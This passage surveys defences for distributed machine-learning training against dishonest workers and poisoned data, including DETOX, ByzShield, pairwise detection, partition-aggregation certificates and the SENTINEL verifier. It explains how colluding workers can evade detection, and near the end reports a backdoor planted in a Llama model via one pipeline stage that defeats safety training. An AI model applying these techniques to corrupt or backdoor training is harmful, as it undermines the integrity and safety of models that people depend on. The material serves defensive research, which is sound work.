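The vote probably provides most of the protection. If five dishonest workers are placed at random in 15 groups of three, there is about a 60% chance that no two of them share a group. In that case, all 15 votes are correct and the attack has no effect. At worst, the five can form a majority in two groups.

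DETOX also made each training step up to three times as fast, although each worker processed 96 examples instead of 32. The server's robust rules were slow, and it now had 15 gradients to combine instead of 45. The workers also finished at more varied times, which eased congestion on the network. When the dishonest workers reversed their gradients, the median with DETOX reached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 five times as fast as the median alone. As with DRACO, the speedup would be smaller in a run that spends most of its time computing gradients, and such a run might even become slower.

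### When the update is still exact

DETOX produces the same update as the honest run only if the dishonest workers capture no group and the server takes a plain average of the votes. But a plain average gives no protection if they capture a group, and the server has to choose its rule without knowing whether they have.

An operator could still use plain averaging and accept a small risk of an inexact update. If five of 45 workers are dishonest, the chance that random groups give an exact update is about 60% with three copies of each gradient, 94% with five and 99.95% with nine. DRACO guarantees an exact update with eleven copies.

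DETOX draws its groups once, so these odds apply to the whole run if the same workers are dishonest throughout. If a different five workers were dishonest at each step, nine copies would still fail about five times in 10,000 steps.

### An attacker who chooses the workers

All of these odds depend on the dishonest workers being placed in groups at random. An attacker who knows the groups and can choose which machines to corrupt will place a bare majority in as many groups as possible. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy (2020) show in *ByzShield* that repetition can then do more harm than good. With 15 workers in groups of three, six dishonest workers can form a majority in three of the five groups, which gives 40% of the workers control of 60% of the votes.

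Secretly drawing new groups at every step should stop attackers who cannot change which machines they control. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy assume a stronger attacker, who knows every assignment and can corrupt different workers at each step.

ByzShield defends against this attacker by giving workers overlapping assignments instead of dividing them into separate groups. In one example, the server splits the batch into 25 shares and arranges them in a 5 × 5 grid, with rows and columns numbered from 0 to 4. Fifteen workers form three families of five. Each worker in the first family takes the five shares where row + column leaves a particular remainder after division by 5. The second family uses 2 · row + column, and the third uses 3 · row + column.

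These sets of cells behave like straight lines with three different slopes. Lines with the same slope never meet, and lines with different slopes meet in exactly one cell. Each share lies on one line of each slope, so it has three copies. Two dishonest workers have at most one share in common, so they can falsify at most 4% of the gradients, compared with 20% if they controlled one of five groups.

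For assignments of this kind, Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy prove that f dishonest workers can falsify at most a fraction

2r(f/n)² / (1 + (r − 1)f/n)

of the gradients. With three dishonest workers out of 15, the bound is 17%, and a search through every possible choice of workers gives an actual maximum of 12%.

After the votes, the server takes the coordinate-wise median of the 25 results. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy tested this on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and five copies of each gradient, always corrupting the most damaging set of workers. Under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, with three or five dishonest workers, ByzShield's accuracy was on average at least 20 percentage points higher than that of DETOX or the median alone. With nine dishonest workers sending reversed gradients, DETOX stayed at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, while ByzShield still trained well but did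 worse than Multi-Krum without repetition.

ByzShield's main drawback is the extra communication, because each worker sends a separate gradient for each of its five shares. With three dishonest workers, a full training run took 10.8 hours, compared with 4 hours for DETOX and 3.1 hours for the median alone.

### Finding liars by comparing every pair

In *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training*, Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy (2022) give every possible set of r workers its own share of the batch. With 15 workers and r = 3, there are 455 shares. Each worker computes 91 of them, and every pair of workers has 13 in common.

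The server links two workers if they agree on all 13. Honest workers always agree, so they are all linked to one another. The server then looks for the largest set of workers in which every pair is linked. If the dishonest workers lie about everything, they have no links to honest workers, and the largest set contains exactly the honest ones. The server ignores the other workers and averages one honest copy of each share.

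When this works and the number of dishonest workers, f, is less than the number of copies of each share, r, every share has at least one honest copy, so the update is exact. Three copies are enough to tolerate two dishonest workers, whereas DRACO needs five. With six dishonest workers and three copies, 20 of the 455 shares have no honest copy, and the server leaves them out.

Colluding workers can avoid detection by lying more selectively. They pick f honest victims and falsify a share only if they form a majority on it and its other holders are all victims. Suppose there are seven workers, of which 1, 2 and 3 are dishonest and 4, 5 and 6 are their victims. Worker 7 agrees with everyone. The server finds two fully linked sets of four, {1, 2, 3, 7} and {4, 5, 6, 7}, and cannot tell which is honest. It falls back on a vote for each share, followed by a median.

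The colluders pay for this disguise by leaving most of the gradients alone. Every share they falsify belongs entirely to the 2f liars and victims. By symmetry, the liars have the majority in exactly half of these shares, so the number they can falsify is

½ · C(2f, r)

where C(2f, r) is the number of ways to choose r workers from 2f. Konstantinidis and colleagues prove that no other strategy can falsify more. The table gives the largest share of gradients an attacker can falsify with 15 workers and, except in the second column, three copies of each gradient.

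| Dishonest workers | No repetition | DETOX | ByzShield | Pairwise detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 20% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 12% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 27% | 40% | 20% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 33% | 40% | 32% | 13% |
| 6 | 40% | 60% | 48% | 24% |
| 7 | 47% | 60% | 56% | 40% |

In tests on CIFAR-10 with two or four dishonest workers and the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, detection raised accuracy by at least 35 percentage points over DETOX and the median alone. It did less well against reversed gradients, which the other defences mostly handle. The batch size must be a multiple of 455, and such large batches can slow learning. Training took up to five times as long as with other methods because each worker sends 91 gradients per step.

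Konstantinidis and colleagues also describe a lighter version for weaker attackers. With 15 workers, it uses only 35 shares, and each pair of workers has one share in common. The server reshuffles the assignment at every step and records disagreements over several steps. When a random set of dishonest workers stayed the same for 50 steps, the server identified all of them within about five steps.

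### Making honest reports more alike

All the schemes above rely on votes, so honest workers have to return matching gradients, which rounding can prevent. Some newer schemes use repetition without voting. Each worker averages the gradients of several shares and sends a single vector to the server, which applies a robust rule to these vectors.

Suppose four shares have the gradients 1, 3, 5 and 7. If each of four workers reports one of them, the reports have a mean of 4 and a variance of 5. If each worker instead averages two neighbouring gradients, with the last paired with the first, the reports are 2, 4, 6 and 4. The mean is still 4, but the variance falls to 2. The error of a robust rule depends on how much honest reports differ, so the same rule now has a smaller error.

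Li and colleagues analyse such a circular assignment in their 2026 paper on cyclic gradient coding. If the server shuffles the shares at every step, repetition multiplies the average variance of the honest reports by

(n − r) / (r(n − 1))

With 100 workers, this factor is 9% for ten copies, 4% for 20 and zero if every worker computes everything. The guarantee for the whole run improves more slowly. Let β² be an upper limit on the variance of the shares' gradients. After long training, the remaining squared gradient is at most of order

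β² · √(κ · n(n − r) / (r · f(n − f)))

compared with β²κ for robust averaging alone. For 100 workers, 35 of them dishonest, and κ = 1.5, repetition starts to help at three copies, and 20 copies reduce the bound to about a third. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so the comparison is rough.

Li and colleagues tested the scheme on a linear regression with 100 examples and 100 workers, 20 of which were dishonest and reversed and doubled their reports. With 20 copies of each gradient, the training loss came very close to DRACO's, which required 41 copies and so about twice the computation. The exact scheme of Hofmeister and colleagues would need only 21 copies, but its server has to query the workers and compute some gradients itself.

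Li, Xiao and Skoglund (2025), in *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks*, found a larger saving in copies in a similar test. They split 1,000 examples among 100 workers so that each gradient had about four copies. With ten dishonest workers sending reversed gradients, the loss was nearly the same as without an attack, while an exact scheme would have needed at least eleven copies.

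They also trained an image classifier on the MNIST digits with 20 dishonest workers out of 100 and about ten copies of each gradient. When each share contained only one kind of digit, the median without repetition did worse than plain averaging. The median with repetition did best of the methods they compared.

Their proof does not cover these experiments. It assumes that the robust rule's distance from the honest mean is at most C times the largest distance of any honest report from that mean, and it requires

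C < 1 / (2√2 · (1 − r/n))

When a fifth of the workers are dishonest, C is about 2.67 for the geometric median. The condition then holds only if at least 87 of 100 workers compute each gradient, more than twice as many as DRACO needs. The 2026 analysis has a much milder condition, requiring only that κ be below about 25 for the test with 20 copies.

Both papers test only reversed gradients, not the small, hidden shifts that are harder to resist.

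The 2026 paper also reduces the amount of data each worker sends. In one version, a worker picks 30 of its report's 100 entries at random, scales them up so that the report is right on average, and sets the others to zero. DRACO cannot work with such reports, because honest workers would keep different entries, so their reports would not fit its code. In a test with 30 dishonest workers out of 100 and three copies of each gradient, the scheme reached a lower loss than the other compressed methods when the server used a trimmed mean with nearest neighbour mixing. However, repetition cannot completely remove the error that compression adds, because honest reports would still differ in which entries they kept even if every worker computed every gradient.

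## Poisoned data and falsified computation

Repeating or auditing a computation can show that a worker computed its gradient correctly, but not that the data were good. Under the definition in Chen and colleagues' DRACO, the server must recover the sum of the gradients on the data it handed out. If someone corrupted those data before training, the correct sum includes the effect of the corruption, and an exact defence returns that sum.

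### What an exact defence does with bad data

Suppose the correct gradients for five shares of a batch are again 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.7. Every worker is honest, but an attacker has planted an extreme example in the fifth share, which raises its gradient from 1.7 to 100. The three workers that compute this share all report 100, so the vote accepts it and the server updates the model with the mean of the five gradients, 20.76. A plain average gave the same result earlier, when the fifth worker lied and reported 100. The median of the five gradients would be 1.0.

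This does not break DRACO's guarantee, because an honest run is defined relative to a particular data set, and here the defended run and the honest run both use the poisoned one. They produce the same model, including any backdoor the attacker planted. More copies of each gradient would not help, and neither would hardware that gives bit-identical results, because 20.76 is the correct answer for these data.

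### Where the poison is

Repetition also requires several workers to have the same data, which is not allowed in a federation that keeps records private. If 100 of 1,000 workers may be dishonest, DRACO must store each data point on 201 workers, according to *Data Encoding for Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Optimization* (2019). In a federation of 1,000 hospitals, each patient's records would have to be sent to 200 other hospitals. Konstantinidis and colleagues acknowledge that their redundancy scheme does not apply to federated learning either.

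Robust averaging works without shared data. Its guarantee covers anything that up to f workers report, including gradients computed correctly from poisoned data. If two of 20 hospitals have corrupt records, at most two reports are affected, and robust averaging limits their influence.

The protection is much weaker if the poison is spread out. Suppose a data centre collects poisoned web pages and shuffles them among 20 workers. All 20 reports then contain a little poison, and none stands out. Shuffling still helps against lying workers, because it makes honest reports more alike. Repetition can also spread the poison. If ten of 100 workers compute each share, ten poisoned shares can reach every worker.

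Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, compare concentrated and spread-out poison. They assume that an attacker can corrupt all the data of f workers, and b of the m examples that each worker holds. The best guarantee any method can give is then an excess loss of order

(f/n) · G²/μ + (b/m) · σ²/μ

G² and μ again stand for the disagreement between workers and the curvature of the loss, while σ² measures how much single-example gradients vary within a worker. Suppose G² is 9, σ² and μ are both 1, and the attacker can corrupt 10% of all the data. Ignoring constants, the excess loss is 0.9 if two of 20 workers hold all the poisoned data and 0.1 if it is spread across every worker. If all workers draw from the same distribution, G is zero and spreading the poison does more harm than concentrating it.

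Workers also have to combine their own examples robustly to achieve this guarantee. If they took plain averages, one extreme example per worker could shift every worker's report by any amount.

### Turning a false gradient into false data

False reports can always imitate poisoned data, but it is less clear whether poisoned data can do everything that false reports can. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proved that it can in one setting, personalised federated learning, where each user trains their own model and the server maintains a global model that stays close to all of them. Users report gradients that pull the global model towards their own models.

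Suppose each model has a single parameter, and ten honest users have so much data that their models stay at 0. Each user's pull is proportional to the distance between their model and the global one, so the global model settles at the average of the users' models. An eleventh user wants to move it to 1, and can convert a false gradient into false data in three steps:

1. The attacker first works out which false gradient would hold the global model at 1. The honest users pull it down with a total strength of 10, so the attacker must pull it up with a strength of 10.
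2. An honest user whose own model was at 11 would send exactly this gradient, because 11 is ten away from 1.
3. The attacker therefore makes up a large number of examples and labels them with a model whose parameter is 11. Honest training on these examples produces a model close to 11, and the average of 11 and ten zeros is 1.

The attacker now follows the training procedure exactly and could show its data to an inspector. If false gradients that converge over time can bring the global model to some target, false data can bring it as close to that target as the attacker likes. The proof assumes convex losses, a constant learning rate and a system in which any user who supplies enough data gets the model that those data describe.

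Farhadkhani and colleagues tried this on the MNIST digits with ten honest users, who had 6,000 images each. The attacker wanted the global model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on, and succeeded with only 2,000 made-up images. But the attack with false gradients failed when the system capped how strongly each user could pull on the global model, which makes that model behave much like a geometric median.

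The theorem also extends known limits on robust training to data poisoning. No algorithm can guarantee that the global model's distance from the honest users' average is less than f/(n − f) times the largest distance between two honest users' models. If five of 20 users are dishonest, this bound is a third of the largest distance between two honest users' models.

Deep networks do not meet the theorem's conditions because many parameter settings give the same behaviour, so the data do not determine a unique setting. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that the result still applies when users train only a network's last layer, provided the attacker can generate inputs that produce the required values in the layer before it.

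### Equal harm in training, unequal harm on new data

Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) studied whether defending a single shared model against arbitrary reports is excessive when bad data are the more realistic threat. They proved that f of n workers with poisoned data can force an excess loss of order (f/n) · G²/μ on any method that trains with gradients. A trimmed mean with momentum achieves the same order even when those f workers can report anything, so protecting against the stronger attacker reduces accuracy little or not at all.

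The earlier example of 15 workers reporting 0 and five reporting 1 helps explain why. The server cannot tell which group is at fault, regardless of whether the faulty workers invented their reports or computed them correctly on bad data.

Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) found in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that falsified computation can do more harm than poisoned data. In the 2024 analysis, honest workers get fresh examples at every step. In practice, workers usually train on a fixed data set, and the model may fit those examples better than new ones. The generalisation error is the model's loss on new data minus its loss on the training data.

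Boudou and colleagues limit this error by measuring stability, which is how much the trained model's loss on any example can change when one honest training example is replaced. They study smallest-maximum-eigenvalue averaging on convex losses whose gradients are never longer than C. If each worker has m examples and f workers have poisoned data, the change after T steps with learning rate γ is at most

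2γC²T · ( f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m) )

Ordinary training by the n − f honest workers also has the second term. The first term is f·m times as large as the second, or 2,000 times with two poisoned workers and 1,000 examples each.

A single example can matter so much because it can change which reports the rule selects. With three workers and one parameter, the rule averages the two closest reports. Suppose the honest gradients are 0 and −1, and a worker with poisoned data reports 0.99. The two closest reports are 0 and 0.99, so the rule returns 0.495. If replacing one of the first worker's ten examples changes that worker's gradient from 0 to −0.1, the two closest reports become −0.1 and −1, and the rule returns −0.55, which reverses the direction of training.

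A worker that falsifies its computation can change the result more than poisoned data can. Suppose the honest gradients are 1 and −1, and no real gradient can be longer than 1. The dishonest worker reports 2, so the rule averages 1 and 2 and returns 1.5. If a replaced example lowers the first worker's gradient to 0.9, the dishonest worker reports a million instead. The rule discards this and averages 0.9 and −1, which gives −0.05. The result has moved by 1.55, compared with about 1.05 in the poisoning example. The dishonest worker gains by sending a vector longer than any real gradient and by reacting to the honest reports, whereas someone who poisons data has to choose the data before training starts.

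For falsified computation, the first term in the bound changes from f/(n − f) to about √(f/(n − 2f)). The table gives both rates for 20 workers, ignoring constant factors.

| Dishonest workers | Poisoned data | False computation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 0.82 | 2.12 |

False computation is proven to be worse only in the last row, because the proof that attackers can achieve the square-root rate requires at least a third of the workers to be dishonest. With two or five dishonest workers, the rate is only an upper bound, so the real harm may be smaller. For fewer attackers, *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound of order f/(n − 2f) for training in which workers add noise to protect privacy. This gives 0.13 for two dishonest workers and 0.5 for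 five, close enough to the poisoning rates that constant factors could account for the difference.

In simulations with 15 workers, Boudou and colleagues found that falsified computation caused a substantially larger generalisation error than poisoned data did, for every number of dishonest workers from one to seven. But they designed the data to produce the worst case, so the difference may be smaller in a typical training run.

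These findings are compatible with the 2024 result. A model's excess loss on new data comes partly from imperfect training and partly from poor generalisation, and only the second part differs between the two threats.

The conflict with the 2022 equivalence is sharper. Boudou and colleagues object that it covers only training without robust averaging. This is a little harsh, since the theorem also applies when the system limits each user's influence. A more important difference is that the attacker in the 2022 theorem can tailor its false data to the honest users' actual data, whereas the attacker in the stability analysis knows only the distributions from which the honest data come.

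### What proofs of correct computation change

A zero-knowledge proof lets a worker prove a statement about its data to the server without revealing the data. Boudou and colleagues suggest using such proofs in distributed training. Each worker would commit to a data set at the start, then prove that its inputs lie within a permitted range and that every report follows from the committed data. This suits a federation because no other member needs a copy of the worker's data.

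A dishonest worker could then only poison its data. With nine dishonest workers out of 20, the stability rate would fall from 2.12 to 0.82. The commitment matters as much as the arithmetic check, because without it a worker could still choose new data at each step in response to the honest reports. The range check also matters, because it limits the size of made-up data points. Farhadkhani and colleagues showed that, in the personalised setting, one such point can steer a linear regression to any target, but its size grows with the number of users.

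Such proofs do not make the data good, so the server still needs robust averaging or some other protection against poison.

### Guarantees of an identical prediction

Another approach accepts that poison may change a model's parameters but guarantees that some of its answers stay the same. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts and trains a model on each. The models vote on every new input. A fixed function of each example's content determines which part it goes into, so adding or removing one example can affect only one part and one vote.

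Suppose 50 models classify a picture, and 32 vote for "dog" and 18 for "cat". Each planted example can at most switch one vote from dog to cat, which narrows the gap by two. The number of planted examples that cannot change the answer is therefore

(32 − 18) / 2 = 7

Seven switched votes produce a tie at 25 each, so if the tie-breaking rule favours cat, the answer is safe against only six planted examples. Deleting an example counts as one change, like planting one, but altering an example counts as two, because it removes the original from one part and may add the new version to another. The answer is therefore safe against three altered examples under either tie-breaking rule.

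The operator can calculate this without clean data. If the data behind the vote of 32 to 18 already contained six planted examples, removing them could not have changed the answer either. The guarantee can also cover false computation. If a different worker trains each model, a lying worker controls only one vote and so counts as one change. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) mentions a similar guarantee for ensembles of federated models with malicious members.

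The training of each model must be deterministic, or its vote could change without any attack. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples and fix the random seeds. The table shows some of their results, and its last column gives the largest number of changes for which at least half of the test images are certain to keep a correct answer.

| Data set | Type of change | Models | Accuracy | Changes tolerated |
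|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Added or removed images | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | Added or removed images | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | Added or removed images | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Added or removed images | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Altered labels | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Altered labels | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

With k models, the guarantee cannot exceed k/2 changes, so a large guarantee needs many models, but each then has less data to learn from. On CIFAR-10, 250 models have about 200 images each, and they disagree so often that the guarantee is weaker than with 50. The guarantees are much better when an attacker can change only labels, because the images can still be trusted and every model can learn from all of them.

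*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general limit on robustness to poisoned data. If the conjecture is true, partitioning and voting come within a constant factor of the best possible defence when the models are as data-efficient as possible.

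Later work improves the voting. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round in which every model chooses between the two leading answers, so models that first voted for other answers still help decide the result. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that one altered label is always enough to switch a model's vote. Suppose ten models vote six to four, the leader wins ties, and switching any one vote takes 20 altered labels. An attacker must switch two votes to change the answer, so it is safe against up to 39 altered labels, whereas the original method guarantees safety against only one.

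For one type of model on CIFAR-10, this raised the median guarantee to 219 altered labels with ten parts, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. Mohgaonkar and colleagues conclude that heavy partitioning may be unnecessary. However, their main calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and Levine and Feizi's own classifiers had already reached 392 with 1,000 parts.

Graphs with few labels and links cannot be divided very far. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) found a limit of about ten parts when an attacker could alter both labels and links, which left hardly any usable guarantee against even one change.

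In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) apply the method to language models. They split 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each part. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the models call a different valid tool. The models chose the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% before fine-tuning, so the guarantee often applies to a wrong answer. Running all 500 models in turn on one processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

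Longer answers are harder to protect because changing one word affects all the words after it. Ghitu and Wicker also trained 20 copies of a model on separate parts of a data set of human preferences. With the original voting method, the guarantee that no word would change covered an average of about six tokens (words or parts of words) against one poisoned example, and half a token against nine examples. Guarantees against a particular harmful continuation covered about 21 tokens against one poisoned example and about nine tokens against nine examples.

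All the copies start from the same pretrained model, and the guarantees cover only the data used to adapt it. Poison in the original training data could affect every copy, and the vote would not reveal it.

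## Weighing the costs and deciding when identical output is needed

Exact and statistical defences offer different guarantees, so a comparison that uses only one measure will usually favour one of them. Comparing only accuracy makes the extra computation for an exact defence look wasted, and every statistical defence fails if the test is whether the output is identical to that of an honest run.

### What a fair comparison measures

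A full comparison needs at least these measures:

| Measure | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Equality with the honest run at every step | Whether any error got through |
| Distance from the honest update | How far an attack can push a single step |
| Accuracy under attack | Whether the model still works |
| Accuracy without an attack | What the defence takes away in every run |
| Behaviour when a trigger is present | Whether the attacker has planted a backdoor |
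| Tolerated share of dishonest workers | When the guarantee stops holding |
| Extra computation, communication and delay | What the operator pays |

Nearly every experiment on defences during training measures accuracy or loss under attack. The most conspicuous omission is a check that the defended run produces the same model as an honest run. Even Chen and colleagues, who promise an identical model, judged DRACO by accuracy and running time. Distance from the honest update usually appears in the proofs but not in the experiments. Few studies test whether an attacker can plant a trigger. Baruch and colleagues did so in 2019, but many later tests of robust averaging measure only how well the model performs on ordinary data.

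The trade-offs are also hard to compare across studies. For example, DRACO needed eleven times as much computation to handle five dishonest workers, but Chen and colleagues did not test how well the geometric median would perform with the same increase.

### Spending the same computation on larger batches

Suppose 45 workers train a model on batches of 180 images, four per worker, and five workers may be dishonest. Exact recovery by voting needs eleven copies of each gradient, so each worker processes 44 images instead of four. The repetition code would use 44 of the workers, in four groups of eleven. With the same computation, robust averaging could give every worker 44 different images.

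If all the workers draw their images from the same distribution, a batch eleven times larger cuts the variance of the honest reports to an eleventh. The smallest possible robustness coefficient κ is f/(n − 2f), here 5/35, or 0.143. At this κ, the squared error is at most 0.143 times the original variance with ordinary batches and 0.013 times with the larger ones. The bound on the error itself falls from 0.38 to 0.11 of the original standard deviation, and no finite batch brings it to zero.

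The table extends the calculation to the Huber rule, whose κ approaches 2f/(n − 3f), and to workers whose data differ. It also includes batches six times larger, because an exact scheme in which the server queries the workers needs only six copies.

| Case | Ordinary batch | 6 times larger | 11 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible rule, similar data | 0.143 | 0.024 | 0.013 |
| Huber rule, similar data | 0.333 | 0.056 | 0.030 |
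| Best possible rule, half the variance due to different data | 0.143 | 0.083 | 0.078 |

In the last row, increasing the batch size eventually helps very little, because it reduces only the half of the variance that comes from random sampling.

When workers' data are alike, a single step of robust averaging lands about as close to the ideal gradient, meaning the gradient over the whole distribution, as a step of an exact defence. Let s² be the variance of the gradient on one image. An exact defence returns the mean over 180 images, whose squared distance from the ideal gradient is about s²/180, or 0.0056s². With 44 images per worker, the best possible robust rule lets an attacker add a squared error of at most 0.143s²/44, or 0.0032s², and the sampling error of the honest workers' mean is only about 0.0006s². However, only the exact defence's update matches the honest run.

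Over many steps, however, sampling errors largely cancel, while an attacker can bias every update in the same direction. Worker momentum can reduce this advantage if the same workers are dishonest throughout training.

In *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yang, Shi and Li (2023) study momentum for workers with similar data and a fixed total number of gradient computations, so a larger batch means fewer steps. The batch size that minimises their bound on the gradient grows with the share of dishonest workers, but only with the cube root of the total computation. By this bound, an operator with eleven times the computation would do best with batches about 2.2 times larger and about five times as many steps.

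Their bound also gives a rough exchange rate between the two kinds of defence. After a long run, its main term is the same as for honest training with a fraction

1 / (1 + κn/2)

of the computation. For 45 workers, this is about 1/4.2 with the best possible rule and 1/8.5 with the Huber rule. An exact defence achieves what honest training would with 1/11 of the computation if it uses voting, or 1/6 if the server questions the workers. Robust averaging can thus be the better buy for an operator who only wants a low loss and whose workers have similar data. The comparison is rough because it sets one upper bound against another, and it also ignores communication, which grows with the number of steps.

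Yang and colleagues tested the effect of batch size by training the image network ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with eight workers. The dishonest workers used the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, and the server took the coordinate-wise median of what the workers sent. Every run made 160 passes over the data, so runs with larger batches took fewer steps.

| Images per worker at each step | No attack | 1 of 8 dishonest | 3 of 8 dishonest |
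|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 92.3% | 86.5% | 33.1% |
| 128 | 90.4% | 89.2% | 66.4% |
| 512 | 87.3% | 87.2% | 83.3% |

The largest batch in the table raised accuracy by 50 percentage points when three workers were dishonest, but lowered it by five points when there was no attack. An operator with eleven times the computation could avoid some of that loss by enlarging the batches without taking fewer steps.

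Larger batches do not help every rule. Under inner-product manipulation, in which dishonest workers send a negative multiple of the honest mean, Krum's accuracy stayed at 10% for every batch size from 32 to 1,024. All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because each is the best final test accuracy from eight learning rates tried for that setting. An operator under attack could not tune the defence this way without repeating the whole run.

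### The argument from random seeds

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. Operators usually pick it arbitrarily and would accept the model that another seed produced. If an attack changes the model no more than a different seed would, there seems to be little reason to compute every gradient eleven times to prevent it. Chen and colleagues accept part of this argument, saying that slightly inexact updates often do not noticeably reduce performance.

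Honest runs differ a great deal. According to *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), changing a single starting weight by the smallest amount the machine can represent, about 6 parts in 100 billion, makes the results vary nearly as much as all the other sources of randomness combined. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) compares 50 training runs of an image network that used the same seed with 50 that used different seeds. Differences in the graphics processors' calculations alone accounted for 74% to 87% of the standard deviation in the scores. Current software can remove much of this variation on machines of one type, but an operator who does not use it already accepts an arbitrary model from a wide range.

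Because one changed digit can lead to quite different parameters, a large distance between two finished models may come from a serious attack or from a harmless rounding difference. Distance is more informative when the tester measures it at each step, starting from the same parameters. For finished models, the tester should compare the spread of results over many attacked runs with the spread over many honest ones.

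The main reply to the argument is that an attacker chooses the direction of the error, whereas changing the seed moves the model in a random direction. Suppose that changing the seed moves a model with a million parameters by a distance of 1, with all directions equally likely. The typical movement in any particular direction, such as one that installs a certain backdoor, is only 1/√1,000,000, or 0.001. An attacker who moves the model by just 0.01 in that direction gets it ten times as far towards the backdoor. Real training does not favour all directions equally, so these numbers are only illustrative, but the same reasoning explains why years of training with different seeds do not produce a model that responds to a particular secret trigger.

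Instability also makes the attacker's task harder. An attacker who changes a single digit once can't easily predict where training will end up, so the change is in effect just a new random seed. To control the outcome, the attacker has to keep interfering during training, or simulate many small changes and choose the one with the most useful result. If one honest run in 1,000 had a flaw the attacker wanted, simulating 1,000 runs would give a 63% chance of finding it. This would take far too much computation for a large model, but might be feasible for a small one or for a short period of fine-tuning.

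An exact defence prevents both strategies if someone other than the attacker fixes the seed and the order of the data beforehand. An attacker who can choose the seed can search for one that helps the attack and then follow the rules perfectly.

The argument from seeds therefore holds for accidental errors and for attacks that only lower the model's general performance. It fails for behaviour that honest training would almost never produce and ordinary tests do not reveal.

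### A backdoor from one part of a language model

A recent experiment on language models shows that ordinary measures may reveal little. In pipeline training, each machine holds a few consecutive layers of the model, called a stage, and passes its results to the machine with the next stage. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations about finance. The model had four stages, and the attacker controlled one.

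That was enough to plant a backdoor. The share of safe replies to harmful requests fell from 80% to 6% when the request contained the trigger. After further safety training, the attack still worked on about 60% of the requests. The loss on held-out finance conversations was almost the same as without the attack.

An operator who looked only at that loss would have concluded that the attack made less difference than a new seed, so the result supports the reply to the argument from seeds. It does not show that statistical defences fail, because Ersoy and colleagues tested none. They also studied only one small model, and an attacker who holds one of four stages controls a larger part of the model than an attacker who holds one machine among hundreds.

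If another machine had repeated the attacker's work from the same parameters and data, its result would have differed from the attacker's at the first step where the attacker interfered. Repetition offers this protection, but *SENTINEL* objects to it mainly because of the extra computation it requires.

### Statistical detection between stages

Robust averaging doesn't suit the signals passed between stages. Workers that hold different stages compute different things, and workers that hold copies of the same stage process different data, so the server cannot take a median of their results. The paper therefore proposes placing trusted machines, called verifiers, between consecutive stages to check whether each signal resembles recent ones.

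Two kinds of signal pass through the verifiers. Activations travel forwards from one stage to the next. Activation gradients travel backwards and show how each activation should change to reduce the loss. SENTINEL handles both in the same way:

1. For the first 1,000 steps of the experiments, only honest workers take part. Each verifier keeps a running average of the signals from its stage, which gives most weight to recent steps.
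2. When outside workers join, the verifier compares each signal with the running average using four measures. These are the average absolute difference, the distance after rescaling, the share of entries whose sign has flipped, and a comparison of the two distributions.
3. It sets the limits from the spread of recent honest differences and adjusts them to keep false alarms below a target such as 1%.
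4. It leaves suspicious signals out of the running average and sends stored average gradients backwards in place of the affected ones, so that training can continue.
5. A signal 100 times over the limit leads to an immediate ban. A worker with smaller violations is banned after five, although 100 clean steps in a row cancel one.

The main experiments trained a Llama model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 workers, arranged as eight copies of a 16-stage model. A quarter of the workers at the stages under attack were dishonest. The table gives some of the results after 5,000 steps.

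| Attack | Attackers caught | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Activations replaced by zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations 100 steps out of date | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Activation gradients 100 steps out of date | 100% | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Activation gradients altered within their normal spread | 79% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Activation gradients reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
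| 1% of activation-gradient signs flipped | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

SENTINEL stopped every attack in the table that would have wrecked the run. The attacks it missed did less damage, which is consistent with the paper's theorem that errors below the detection limit can move the result only by an amount proportional to that limit. The damage was not negligible, though, since a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 means the model typically gives the correct next token about 16% less probability.

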